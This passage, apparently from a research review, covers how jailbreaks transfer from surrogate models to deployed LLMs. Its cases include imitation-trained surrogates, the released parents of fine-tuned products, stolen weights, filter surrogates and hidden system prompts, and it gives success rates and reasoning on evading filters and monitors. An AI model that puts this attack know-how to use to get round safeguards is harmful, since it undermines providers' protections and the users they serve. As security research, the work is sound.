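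An attacker can also make a surrogate more similar to the target. Angell and colleagues collected a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a model from another family to imitate them. In the largest of three tests, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means that the number of neighbours the two models shared, out of 100 for each prompt, rose from about 44 to about 59. Jailbreaks found on the surrogate then transferred better in all three tests. The target received no harmful requests during this training, so a filter for harmful content would have had nothing to flag. A monitor for model copying might still notice 52,000 requests, but most of the gain in similarity came early in training, so fewer might be enough.

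### Transfer from a released model to its fine-tuned versions

Many companies build products by fine-tuning a model that someone else has released. They keep the fine-tuned weights secret, but an attacker can download the parent model. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, measured how much that helps. They fine-tuned eight open chat models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on five tasks each. They then built jailbreaks on each parent and tried them on its fine-tuned versions, without using any feedback from those versions. For comparison, they ran two of the same searches with full access to the fine-tuned target. The table averages their results over the eight model families.

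| Search | Run on the target itself | Run on the released parent |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 60% | 37% |

Developing the attacks on the parent model preserved 44% of GCG's success and 62% of AutoDAN's. The losses varied by model family. GCG's success rate fell from 35% to 12% on Llama 3 8B and from 70% to 40% on Baichuan2 7B.

These attackers could not check their candidates on the target. If an attacker could build ten new candidates for the same request, and each independently had a 22% chance of working, trying them all on the target would give a 92% chance that at least one worked. Tan and colleagues did not test this, and for some requests probably no candidate would work.

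Their own method did better without any checking. It looks in the parent's internal activations for signs that a jailbreak will survive fine-tuning, and it succeeded 76% of the time on average, more than either search run directly on the target. It had an advantage because the attacker also fine-tuned four other versions of the parent to learn those signs. Many success rates were above 60% even with the wrong parent, so shared ancestry can't explain all of its success.

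Further changes to the target made only a modest difference. The method averaged 75% on versions fine-tuned for general instructions. Additional training on human preferences, which developers often use to make models safer, reduced this to 67%. Storing the target's weights at lower precision left the average between 74% and 76%.

Other attacks depend much more on whether the surrogate is related to the target. *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (2025) tested models trained to ignore injected instructions. An attack built on a defended Llama 3 8B worked 63.9% of the time on a Llama 3.1 8B with a similar defence, while attacks built on Mistral and Qwen models never worked on that target. An attacker therefore gains a lot from knowing which model a product is based on, and *Misrouter* (2026) notes that fingerprinting methods can help identify it.

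Even a closely related model can be a poor surrogate when the attack must use an image to control what the target writes. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes four models that started with identical weights and were trained on overlapping data. An image built on one model raised the harmfulness of its replies to about 87.5%. On the other three, the same image raised harmfulness from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

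### What an exact copy restores

Stolen weights are the limiting case, in which the surrogate is the target model itself. No published experiment appears to have used a commercial model's stolen weights to attack the service they came from. The closest evidence comes from open models used as their own surrogates, as in the Vicuna test that reached 79.1%. The claims below about deployed systems are therefore inferred from how those systems work.

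With the weights, an attacker can compute every logit and gradient for any prompt, whatever the provider's interface hides. They can also measure how often the model complies with each prompt, which may take thousands of queries, without sending any of them to the provider. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers thieves who compress the weights to get them out of a data centre, which could make the copy inexact. But lower precision hardly affected transfer in the tests by Tan and colleagues, so a moderately compressed copy would probably still be a very good surrogate.

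Someone who has a model's weights may have little reason to jailbreak the service that runs it. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a review of the risks of open models, cites work showing that anyone with the weights can cheaply fine-tune away the model's refusals. The deployed system remains a target for prompt injection, because it can read other people's documents and act on their accounts. A copy of the model would be especially useful for prompt injection, since the attacker may get only one attempt and never see the reply.

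A copy of the model's weights does not include any separate filters the service uses. Suppose an attacker learns from the copy that the model complies with a certain kind of prompt 90% of the time, but the service's filters pass only 5% of such prompts. If compliance and passing the filters are independent, each new prompt has a 4.5% chance of success. The attacker would need about 50 prompts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and the filters would flag about 48 of them. The attacker can't use the copy to learn which of two blocked prompts came closer to passing, so the search against the filters is label-only again. The UK AI Security Institute's search against Anthropic's classifiers worked this way, and a copy of the main model would not have provided the classifiers' scores.

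Attackers can build surrogates for filters too. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) attacked a set of filters they had built themselves, and succeeded 71% of the time when they could query the filters and 33% of the time when they had no access to them. Angell and colleagues recommend separate filters because training a surrogate to imitate the main model weakens any safeguard that exists only in that model's weights.

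A hidden system prompt causes a different problem. The service computes $P(y\mid s,x)$ for a reply $y$, where $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ is the user's message. An attacker who doesn't know $s$ has to omit it or guess, and so gets exact scores for the wrong input. The size of the error depends on how strongly the system prompt affects the reply. Extracting the prompt, as in the leakage tests by Kaneko and Baldwin, removes the problem.

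Anyone who attacks a hosted open-weight model is in this position without any theft, because they can download the exact weights but can't see the host's filters or system prompt.

The copy also goes out of date if the provider trains the model further after the theft, because the stolen version is then the parent of the deployed one. Judging roughly from the results of Tan and colleagues, a GCG search on the copy would keep less than half of its success, and their strongest method would keep much more.

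There is less evidence from commercial updates. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacking model trained against Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The training also improved its attacks on version 1.3, which Meta had described as more resistant to prompt injection. *REPRO* (2026) reports that attacks found on Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with little change, but it does not measure how often. In the 2024 study of image jailbreaks, by contrast, images built to jailbreak a model after one pass through its training data stopped working once the model was trained for further passes on the same data.
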